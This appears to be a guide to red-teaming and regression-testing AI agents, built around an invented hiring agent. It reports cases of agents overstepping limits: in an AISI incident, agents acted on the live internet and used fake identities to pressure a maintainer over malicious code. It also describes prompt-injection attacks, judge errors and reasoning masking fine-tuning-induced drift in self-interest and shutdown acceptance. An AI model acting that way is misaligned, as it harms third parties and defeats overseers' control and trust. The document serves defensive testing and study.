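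The attacking model doesn't have to be large. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, starting from R1's successful attacks. Its success rate against GPT-5-mini rose from 25.9% to 49.7%, comparable to the 671-billion-parameter R1's, and it wrote only a third as much text. Training an attacker makes sense for somebody who tests many agents or tests one often. For a single test, using an existing model would be cheaper.

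The agents in this study were simpler than those a firm would use. They worked alone with simulated tools, and the researchers set the models' reasoning to its lowest level to save money.

Adaptive attacks need extra care in a test for bias, because an attacking model might word the reference letter differently for each name. The invented firm should therefore freeze the wording before it adds the letter to a new group of matched sets.

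### Tools that map the agent first

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking what an agent can do against what its developers have declared, since the agent may have undocumented tools or accept values outside the permitted range. Without this check, testers may miss some attacks, such as planting a note in an agent they didn't know kept notes.

Software can do some of this work. In *RIFT-Bench*, Levi, Betser and colleagues (2026) describe a program that automatically extracts an agent's structure and then attacks the agent with 105 adaptive probes. They ran it on 45 systems with varied designs, which would be difficult with a test suite written for one set of tools.

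*ASPIRE* (2026) describes a testing tool that maps how attacker-controlled content could travel through a tool and the model's planning to a harmful action. The testing tool updates this map during the test and gives each route a status, such as untested, supported by evidence or blocked, which helps it choose the next test. In the invented agent, one route runs from a reference letter to a memory note to the decision about the next applicant. If the map still showed that route as untested, the firm would know about a gap that it could not see from a success rate.

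A map also lets a tester examine one part of a route at a time. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes how Ghosh and colleagues insert hostile content at a chosen point in the agent's workflow and measure its effects at later points. The invented firm could write a forged note straight into the agent's memory to see whether the agent acts on it. It would need a separate test to find out whether an applicant could get the note there.

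Mapping tools are most useful when an agent has many tools or when the tester didn't build it. The invented agent has only four steps, so its developers could draw the map by hand.

### What 674 attacks in three hours amounted to

Automation can make attacks quick to run. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present a tool from their company, Dreadnode, that plans and runs tests from instructions in ordinary language. In their demonstration, it ran 674 attacks in about three hours without anybody writing code. The attacks consisted of 7,727 trials and had 68 goals, covering harmful content and bias. The reported success rate was 85%.

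That figure is the number of "findings", 573, divided by the number of attacks. The paper labels only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full successes, with 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The full and partial successes total 421, the same as the number of findings rated medium severity or higher, so the other 152 findings, all low severity, appear to be refusals.

The paper also reports success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack methods. No average of those rates can be as low as 85%, so the paper must use more than one measure of success.

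There are other reasons for caution. The target was Llama 4 Scout, a mid-sized language model from 2025, not an agent. One model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged them. The paper's highlighted example of bias is a job description in gendered language rather than a biased decision about an applicant. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can have the same biases as the models they assess, and say they did not compare their tool's choice of attacks with an expert's.

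A fast tool is still useful for finding promising attacks. The invented firm could run one overnight, then repeat those attacks with matched sets, controls and a judge it has checked.

### Scoring the action

A written refusal is poor evidence that an agent behaved well, since the models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested sometimes refused in writing after attempting a forbidden tool call. Similarly, in one run published by Zhou and colleagues, an email agent received a fake security notice, clicked the link and then warned its user that the message was phishing. A judge who read only the warning would have approved of the agent's behaviour. After two rounds of rewriting, the attack succeeded, and the agent retrieved the user's password and sent an email.

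The best evidence is therefore the recorded action or the final state of the system. For the invented agent, this means the decision in the firm's records and the email in the outbox. The recorded action and the final state can differ. If the agent tries to reject an applicant but the tool crashes, the log contains the attempt but the firm's records are unchanged. The specification has to state in advance whether an attempt counts as a failure.

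A program can check facts like these consistently and with little effort. A person or a model has to read the text to catch other failures, such as rejection emails that are more dismissive towards one group.

The log should also contain enough detail to explain each failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that when testers cannot explain a failure from the log, they should count it as two findings, one about the agent and one about the log.

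The scoring software can also have faults. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents a program that audits agent tests for eight kinds of flaw. These include correct answers that the agent can read during the test, overly loose text matching, and scoring code that passes a run by default. Another is a model judge that receives the agent's output without protection against any instructions it contains. If the invented agent quoted an applicant's hidden command in its notes, the command could influence the judge too.

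### Checking the judge against people

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their judge. They checked it by labelling 100 runs themselves, and the judge agreed with them on 94. All 100 came from agents running GPT-5-mini, so the check doesn't show how accurate the judge was on the other two models. An overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge tends to miss successful attacks or to count failed ones as successful.

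Chouldechova and colleagues show why the type of error matters. Let *a* be the true success rate, *h* the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. The measured rate will on average be

*m* = *ha* + *f*(1 − *a*).

In their example, attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge gives the right verdict on 80% of runs for each system. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge has an *h* of 76% and an *f* of 16% on the first system, and an *h* of 90% and an *f* of 30% on the second.

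A judge's errors can also create a false difference between groups if they are more common for one group. Suppose a model judges whether the invented agent's rejection emails are dismissive, and 10% of the emails to each group really are. The judge recognises 90% of the dismissive emails in each group, but it wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable emails to group A and 15% of those to group B, perhaps because the agent words them differently. The measured rates are 13.5% and 22.5%, so the firm would see a nine-point gap that doesn't exist.

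If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*a* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*).

For group B, this is (22.5 − 15) ÷ (90 − 15), or 10%. The correction requires enough human labels, because error rates estimated from a handful of runs may be badly wrong.

The labels have to cover runs that the judge passed as well as runs that it flagged, or the tester won't discover what the judge missed. The labellers should not see the judge's verdict or, where possible, the applicant's name. The tester should then measure the judge's errors separately for each group, each version of the agent and each type of attack.

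Chouldechova and colleagues cite several studies in which judges made more errors on some models or attacks than on others. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Other judges have counted nonsensical output as a successful attack, which would exaggerate the success of attacks that confuse a model.

### Why many success rates cannot be compared

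Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if they accurately measure the same kind of success. Many published comparisons use rates that measure different kinds.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of getting Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests. The method that scored 31% had one attempt per request. The method that scored 89% had 392, because it collected eight responses under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the best one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

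In a repeat of the experiment, the chance of success on a single attempt stayed at about 20% under most settings, so much of the method's apparent advantage came from counting the best of many attempts.

Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues submitted 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it does better than repetition.

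### How 5% becomes 72%

If an attack has a probability *p* of working on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

Suppose a forged letter has a 5% chance of getting a particular unqualified applicant past the invented agent. The chance of at least one success is 14% over three attempts, the limit in the firm's specification, and 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, over 25 attempts. The 5% figure is relevant if people can apply only once, and the 72% figure if somebody can apply 25 times under different names.

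The formula works for a single case but not for an average across cases. Suppose the letter works 10% of the time on half the applications and never on the other half. The average is still 5%, but 25 attempts on each application would succeed at least once for only 46% of them.

CAISI found a similar pattern when it tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% across 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, each task would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, so testers should run the repeated attempts rather than calculate their result from an average. CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because stealing a user's files is more serious than sending a harmless email.

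The control needs as many attempts as the attack. If an ordinary letter gets an unqualified applicant through 2% of the time, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 25 attempts. The forged letter therefore raises the chance from 40% to 72%. Comparing 25 attempts with the forged letter against one with the ordinary letter would make the increase look like 2% to 72%.

Success rates also depend on when the tester stops. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a tool that uses stopping rules to concentrate a limited number of queries where they are most productive, and reports the total number of dialogues as a measure of effort. Concentrating queries is a sensible way to find failures, but if most attempts target the agent's weakest points, the success rate will overstate how vulnerable the agent is in general.

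The success rate can depend just as much on which cases are counted. Zhou and colleagues reported that R1's attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 45.6% of the cases that the agent had initially refused, but in 72.6% of all cases. These figures imply that about half of all cases had worked without any rewriting.

### What to report with a success rate

A success rate needs enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test. The report should state:

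- **Attempts:** how many each case received, whether one success was enough, and whether the control had the same number.
- **Stopping rule:** what ended the attempts on each case and what ended the whole test.
- **Cases:** how the tester chose them, which ones the percentage includes, and whether the tester developed the attack on different cases.
- **Judge:** who or what decided, under which written criterion, and how often it agreed with human labels for each group and version.
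- **Settings:** the exact model, the date, the temperature and the reasoning level.
- **Scaffold:** the system prompt, tools and control code, and what was in memory when each run began.

The invented firm might report that 9 of 60 unqualified applicants got through within three attempts with a forged letter, compared with 3 of 60 with an ordinary letter of the same length. It would also say that it fixed the wording before the test, reset the agent's memory before every attempt and read the decisions from its database.

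The firm should also keep the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments partly because other researchers' logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the success rates on a common basis.

### Keeping the test contained

Before the first run, the tester has to plan for the possibility that the agent will misbehave. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, shows what can happen without such a plan.

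In July, AISI ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

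AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber-security filters to measure their full capabilities, so the agents had not escaped from the test environment. It had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. But some agents overstepped even with correct instructions. AISI says it doesn't know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

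The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through the Tor anonymity network. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own.

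One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. This affects the statistics as well as safety, because runs are not independent attempts if their agents can help each other.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting real people. That instruction is worth including, but eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* concludes that prompts alone cannot keep agents within approved limits. AISI now plans to require a specific justification for internet access, add monitoring that can block an action during a run, and check that agents can complete each task by the intended route.

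Strict isolation can make a test less realistic. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a benchmark, RAS-Eval, that exposed 32 types of failure when agents' tools really ran but only 16 when they were simulated. A good compromise is to run real software on an isolated copy of the system. For instance, when CAISI tested whether an agent would download and run a malicious program, it gave the agent a command line inside a container that stood in for the user's computer.

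The invented firm's agent has less scope for harm than one trained for hacking, but it can still email strangers and alter employment records. A contained test of it would need these precautions:

- **Network:** the agent can reach the model and a local copy of the professional register, and nothing else.
- **Records:** the applications are fictional, and the agent writes its decisions to a copy of the firm's database.
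- **Email:** the email tool saves each message to a file, because a made-up address may belong to a real person.
- **Permissions:** the agent uses accounts that work only in the test, and it cannot read or change the scoring program or the logs.
- **Separation:** each run starts from a clean copy of the system, unless the test concerns what the agent remembers.
- **Limits:** the control code ends a run that exceeds a set time, cost or number of tool calls.
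- **Stopping:** a monitor halts a run if the agent attempts a forbidden action, and a named person can halt every run at once.

The firm should test these controls before the first attack, for example by having a harmless script request an outside website and checking that the network blocks it. It should also practise stopping a run halfway through. A tool may keep working through queued requests after the model is switched off, so the stop has to cancel the queue and preserve the log.

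## Comparing two versions of an agent

Once its test runs safely, the invented firm can repeat it whenever the agent changes. Putting the new version's score beside last month's isn't enough, because the two scores may differ by chance or because something else has changed since. A sound comparison takes six steps:

1. Record the full configuration of both versions.
2. Freeze a set of test cases.
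3. Run the old version against itself to measure the noise floor.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same cases under the same conditions.
5. Compare the results case by case.
6. If behaviour has changed, change one component at a time to find the cause.

### The configuration and the cases

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, define an agent as *A* = (*M*, Σ, *P*). *M* is the model, Σ is the external state (the agent's role description, memories and standing rules), and *P* is the protocol, which covers the task and the format of the prompts. A model update replaces *M* and leaves Σ and *P* unchanged. For the invented agent, the record would cover the settings and scaffold details that the firm reports with a success rate, along with the data that the tools use. The firm should keep copies of the files themselves, because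 a label such as "the June prompt" may refer to three different drafts.

An unmodified model's results can also vary between server instances, by up to about three percentage points in Kaplan's (2026) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A firm that rents a hosted model can't choose the server, but it can alternate test runs of the two versions so that any disturbance affects both.

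Comparing two versions of an agent means running the old version again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats rerunning both systems on the same items as a condition of any valid paired analysis. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the firm has only stored results and can't tell whether a difference came from the update or from a change in the server or tools. The firm should therefore make the comparison before the old model's retirement date.

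*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen test suite that covers bias and past failures. It lists the changes that should trigger a rerun: a new model or provider, new prompt templates, a new way of ranking retrieved documents, or a major update to the documents. An agent also needs a rerun after a change to its tools or memory. The suite checks for broken constraints, such as weaker refusals or worse bias scores, and doesn't require the new version to produce the same text as the old one.

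In ordinary software, engineers can often tell from a code change which tests it could affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which questions it affects. If the invented firm edited only the instruction about certificates, it would still have to rerun the cases about employment gaps.

### The old version against itself

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured how much the text varies when two small models receive the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Answers with different wording can still contain the same decision, so a tester has to measure how much the decisions themselves vary between runs.

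A steady total can hide much of that noise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) retested unchanged models on engineering problems, some of which contained a flaw. In one set of 18 flawed problems, Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. The second time, it failed to reject four problems it had rejected before and rejected three it had previously missed.

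Suppose the invented firm runs its old version twice on the same 200 applications, resetting the agent's memory before each run. A result is a pass if the decision matches the stated requirements. Between the two runs, seven results change from pass to fail and five from fail to pass. The firm should therefore expect about 12 changes in 200 even without an update. It should also run the new version twice, because an update can make an agent more erratic without changing its average behaviour.

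### Comparing case by case

The firm now runs the new version on the same 200 applications, each of which describes a different person. The invented results are:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 162 | 18 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 14 |

The old version fails on 20 of the 200 applications (10%) and the new one on 32 (16%), a rise of six percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 24 applications whose result changed. The new version fails on 18 that the old one passed and passes 6 that the old one failed, and (18 − 6) ÷ 200 = 6%.

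Another 200 applications would give a slightly different answer. The standard error estimates how far a result like this typically lies from the true value. If *b* cases change from pass to fail, *c* change from fail to pass, and there are *n* cases in all, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

The standard error here is √(24 − 0.72) ÷ 200, or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about 1.3 to 10.7 points. If the firm repeated the test many times with fresh applications, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The update has probably made the agent worse, but the firm can't tell whether the rise is nearer one point or ten.

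The exact McNemar test measures how surprising the split between 18 and 6 would be if the update had done nothing. An unchanged agent is as likely to pass a case and then fail it as to fail it and then pass it, so each changed result is like a coin toss. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) defines the *p*-value as the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Of the 16,777,216 ways 24 coins can fall, 190,051 give six heads or fewer, and the same number give six tails or fewer. The *p*-value is therefore 380,102 ÷ 16,777,216, or about 0.02, which is not the probability that the update was harmless.

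If the firm had ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 200, the interval would have run from about −0.6 to 12.6 points, which includes zero. Some software loses the precision that pairing provides. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), a tool called agentrial runs an agent several times and tests for regressions with Fisher's exact test, which is meant for separate samples.

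The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the firm had submitted 50 applications under four names each, a change in how the agent read one application could have altered four results. The firm would then have had to treat the four copies of each application as one case.

### Why 24 changed decisions are not 24 effects

The null test produced 12 changes without any update, so about half of the 24 could be noise, and a single run of each version can't show which ones. A developer who tried to work out how the update caused each of the 18 new failures would spend much of that time trying to explain random variation.

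The update may also have affected applications whose results stayed the same. Suppose it lowered the agent's chance of handling one application correctly from 95% to 70%. That application would still pass in both runs about two times in three. The update may therefore have affected more or fewer than 24 applications. The net figure, 12 more failures in 200 applications, is a better estimate of the damage because changes due to noise tend to cancel out.

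The net figure has the opposite weakness, since real changes can cancel out too. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared versions of a tool-using agent with model weights stored at different levels of precision to save memory. Of 67 tasks, the 3-bit version failed seven that the 8-bit version had passed, and passed eight that it had failed (*p* = 1.0). The 2-bit version lost 21 tasks and gained one compared with the 8-bit version. The 3-bit version showed no overall decline, but only a null test could show whether its 15 changes exceeded the noise.

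To identify the affected cases, the tester has to run each one several times in each version. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but Cacioli classed 11.0% of the questions as reliably improved and 10.3% as reliably worse. Comparing single runs at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions whose answers flipped between right and wrong in those runs, 83 had not reliably changed.

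The test for a reliable change was lenient, though. It required a difference of at least two right answers in ten, which chance alone would produce about half the time on a question the model gets right half the time. The median change was five answers in ten, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

The same kind of table can compare bias if each case is a pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the case fails when the two get different decisions. A more erratic agent would also fail more cases without being more biased, so the invented firm would need to measure a separate noise floor for each version, meaning how often its decision changes when the same application is run again.

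The firm also has to compare the two versions on subsets of the test set, because an overall improvement can hide a decline in some of them. In *CASPER* (2026), one edit to a coding agent's prompt raised the share of problems the agent solved from 37.8% to 62.4%, but performance fell in 12 of 60 subsets of the problems. Some small subsets will always look worse by chance, so the firm should name the subsets it cares about most, such as borderline applications from each group, before it sees the results.

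### Finding the component responsible

Suppose the firm changed both the model and the system prompt, and the failure rate rose from 10% to 16%. It can run the two missing combinations:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 12% |
| New model | 11% | 16% |

In these invented figures, the new model alone adds one point and the new prompt alone adds two. Together they add six, so three points come from the combination. If the firm had only tested each change separately against the old version, it would have explained half of the rise.

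Kang and colleagues found a case of a model and its instructions interacting. They gave three models the same role description and the same memories of resisting pressure to break rules, then tested each model on 96 compliance decisions built from one scenario in each of 12 regulated fields. They ran each decision five times in each of four setups, for a total of 5,760 runs across the three models. One setup was an exact repeat, which served as the null test, and another left out the role description and memories.

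Two of the three model swaps changed behaviour by more than repeat runs did. Compliance differed by 3.3 points between GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma4-31B, and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, which was within the noise. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. Without them, Gemma would have dropped from the most compliant of the three to below GLM's normal level. An operator therefore can't assume that instructions tuned on one model will work on its replacement.

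Asking the agents how they would act did not reveal these differences. Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and every model expressed a strong commitment to the policy every time. The differences were small, and one of the two intervals barely excluded zero. The researchers also didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and many of the 96 decisions were variants of one another. The size of the differences is therefore less certain than the finding that the self-reports failed to predict them.

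*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested the same models alone and inside several scaffolds built for scientific work. An adaptive attack called PAIR got GPT-5.5 to comply with 2% of harmful requests alone, but with 38% to 60% inside a scaffold. The effect depended on the scaffold. When the researchers made harmful requests directly, all four models they tested complied about as often in one scaffold, STELLA, as they did alone, or slightly less often.

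Benign changes to an agent can also make it less safe. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers revised only the files of written procedures that their agents used, and selected revisions by how well they worked on legitimate tasks. Performance on those tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points, but the agents also committed more safety violations when given harmful requests. The researchers suggest that better procedures help an agent complete harmful tasks as well as legitimate ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), stored records of harmless past tasks led some agents to act on requests that they had previously handled safely, often because the records made them more likely to press on with the task.

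Prompt edits take the least work of any change, and their effects are easy to underestimate. In *CASPER*, an edit that mainly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work lowered the coding agent's success rate from 56.4% to 50.6%. Evidence about how prompts affect bias comes mostly from systems that aren't agents. *RupeeBias* (2026) found that asking for a fair and unbiased response reduced demographic bias in most models but increased it in others. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) studied image generators that use a language model, and found that their default system prompts contributed to demographic skew. For example, the request "an actor" often produced an image of a white man. Both results are reasons to rerun the matched sets after a prompt edit, though neither shows how an edit would affect a hiring agent.

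### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan's October 2026 study measures changes in a model's behaviour using the kind of checks a laboratory applies to a scale. The laboratory confirms that the scale gives the same reading twice for the same object, tests it with known weights, and states the smallest difference it can detect. Kaplan did the equivalent for two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

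Kaplan gave the models known doses of harmful training by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The main comparison was with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning itself can change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

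Kaplan measured the results with three sets of questions. The first 30 tested for what Kaplan calls self-interest by asking whether the model would decline resources or influence beyond what its task needed. Another 30 asked whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and the last 35 were harmful requests. Each question in the first two sets had six paraphrases. Because paraphrases tend to get similar answers, Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

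Keeping the sets separate was important. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the combined score for a model trained only on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose to study self-interest partly because of this result. Choosing a measure this way tends to exaggerate the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, and the score on these fell by 12 points.

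In the null tests, each of 40 model setups answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three points, and the differences averaged out to 0.6. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 tests, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models and only 2% to 16% from the automated scorer, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better scorer.

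The smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, that was about three points when Qwen reasoned first, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, whose answers varied more. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. By the same rule, the invented firm's comparison of 200 applications, with a standard error of 2.4 points, would reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more. Halving that threshold would take four times as many applications.

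The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

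With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, the same weights already showed a 30-point shift at 75%. The model's internal activity was consistent with the second result, since at 75% the signal for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the model trained only on harmful advice.

A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate experiment with the model trained on 75% harmful data, self-interest fell by 21 points with no reasoning but by only five after 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences). Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of the shift, but this result was less certain. Kaplan considers several explanations. The harmful training contained no reasoning, so it may mainly have changed how the model answers without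 reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. Finally, reasoning pushed every version close to a perfect score, which left less room for differences, but this is unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points.

For an operator, the reasoning setting is part of the agent's configuration. If the invented firm tested its agent with reasoning on and later turned reasoning off to save money, the earlier result would no longer apply.

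The study doesn't show how large such shifts are in practice. It used two small models in a chat format, produced the changes deliberately and did not test a provider's updates. Most doses had only one training run. Two automated judges also rated the questions as very test-like, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. None of the questions concerned social bias, so a hiring firm could adopt Kaplan's procedure but would need its own cases and noise estimate.

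### Failing to find a change and ruling one out

A comparison that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one. To claim that an update is safe, the firm has to show that any change is smaller than a stated size, which it should choose before the test.

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method tests separately for a rise and a fall, each at the 5% level.

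Two of Kaplan's results show no significant change in self-interest, but one is compatible with a much larger change than the other. For Qwen with reasoning on and 75% harmful data, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so any change was probably no larger than three points in either direction. With reasoning off and 25% harmful data, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3. It would be easy to report the second result as "no significant drift", although it is compatible with a fall of nine points.

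Suppose the invented firm will accept a rise of up to three percentage points in its failure rate. It tests a minor prompt edit on 200 applications, and nine results change from pass to fail while eight change from fail to pass. The *p*-value is 1.0, because 17 changes can't split more evenly. But the 90% interval for the change in failure rate runs from about −2.9 to 3.9 points, so the firm hasn't shown that the edit meets its limit. If it tested 800 applications and found the same proportions (36 and 32), the interval would run from about −1.2 to 2.2 points, which would show that the edit meets the limit.

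A bound applies only to the setup that produced it. The same Qwen weights stayed within three points with reasoning on but moved by 30 points with reasoning off.

### A judge that errs differently on each version

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be perfect to detect drift. If its blind spots and biases are the same for both versions, they cancel out. A null test can't check this condition, because both of its runs come from the same version.

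In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that the condition often fails. Three model judges assessed code written by successive versions of a coding agent, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the code. In 32 of 60 comparisons between versions, the judge's errors had detectably shifted the result. Judges were more likely to accept incorrect code if it came from a stronger agent. One change to an agent lowered its true success rate by 0.4 points, but two of the judges' verdicts implied improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

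In Li's study, correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. The study looked at coding rather than bias, and software tests can be wrong. But the result is a good reason for the invented firm to check its judge against human labels on both versions, without telling the labellers which version wrote each email.

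### Replayed and fresh attacks

Attacks that worked on the old version are an obvious test for the new one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building a test set from past failures and incidents and running it before each release. Because the attacks stay the same, a change in their success rate beyond the noise floor reflects a change in the agent.

Replaying saved attacks on a new version can still mislead the firm if it compares the results with the attacks' original success. Suppose it saves 40 reference letters that each got an unqualified applicant through once. Some succeeded by luck, and when the firm tries all 40 again on the unchanged agent, only 28 work. If 27 work on the new version, the update has made almost no difference, but a comparison with the original 40 would suggest that it had blocked about a third of the attacks. The firm therefore has to replay the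 letters on both versions.

A fixed set of attacks is also a poor test for weaknesses that appeared with the update. The new version may have a tool that no old attack uses, or its developers may have trained it to resist those particular attacks. New attacks can find weaknesses that a fixed set misses, as CAISI's did in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but then the two versions are not tested in the same way. If the red team has become more skilled or has spent longer on the new version, its success rate will rise even if the agent is no weaker.

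To limit this problem, the firm can have the same team attack each version for the same length of time, then measure the attacks on applications that the team hasn't seen. The invented results might be:

| Attacks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed from earlier tests | 30% | 12% |
| Fresh, written for that version | 33% | 35% |

The new version resists the known attacks much better, but it is about as easy to break as the old one for somebody who studies it. Averaging the two rows would show the attack success rate falling from 31.5% to 23.5%, which describes neither result. The firm should report the two results separately, along with the time the team spent.

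The firm should also run the attacks written for the new version on the old one. If they work equally well on both, the update didn't create the weakness, and going back to the old version won't remove it. The software that Bousetouane describes has a library of attack scenarios that testers can extend and rerun on each version. When the firm adds successful attacks to its own set, it should give the enlarged set a new version number and also keep reporting results on the original set. Otherwise, a rise in the success rate may only mean that the attacks have improved.

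## What repeated tests have found about drift

Since 2023, several studies have found AI services behaving differently from one test to the next, but few measured how much an unchanged service varies. Kaplan reviews five studies of changes in models' behaviour and notes that none reports the smallest change it could detect.

Some tests compare a model's behaviour across dates or releases, and the provider may have changed the model in between. The rest follow an agent as it works, while the weights stay fixed and only the prompt text changes.

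### Changes between releases

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which partly explained its lower scores. The paper also reported how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, with rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan describes these rates as the closest published counterpart to a null test. The models are long out of date, but the study gave researchers a reason to retest a service instead of assuming that it behaves the same way because its name hasn't changed.

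According to Kaplan, Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) followed moral values across released editions of 14 models. Models change between announced editions, so the open question is whether their values moved by more than the noise floor.

### Floating and pinned names

A firm that rents a model requests it by name. A floating name, such as one ending in "latest", points to whichever version the provider currently chooses. A pinned name refers to one version and often includes a date. Behaviour is expected to change under a floating name, but a change under a pinned name suggests that the provider has altered something it appeared to hold fixed.

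*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how the model behind the floating name gpt-5-chat-latest responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders marked every reply for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. Between August and October 2025, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed.

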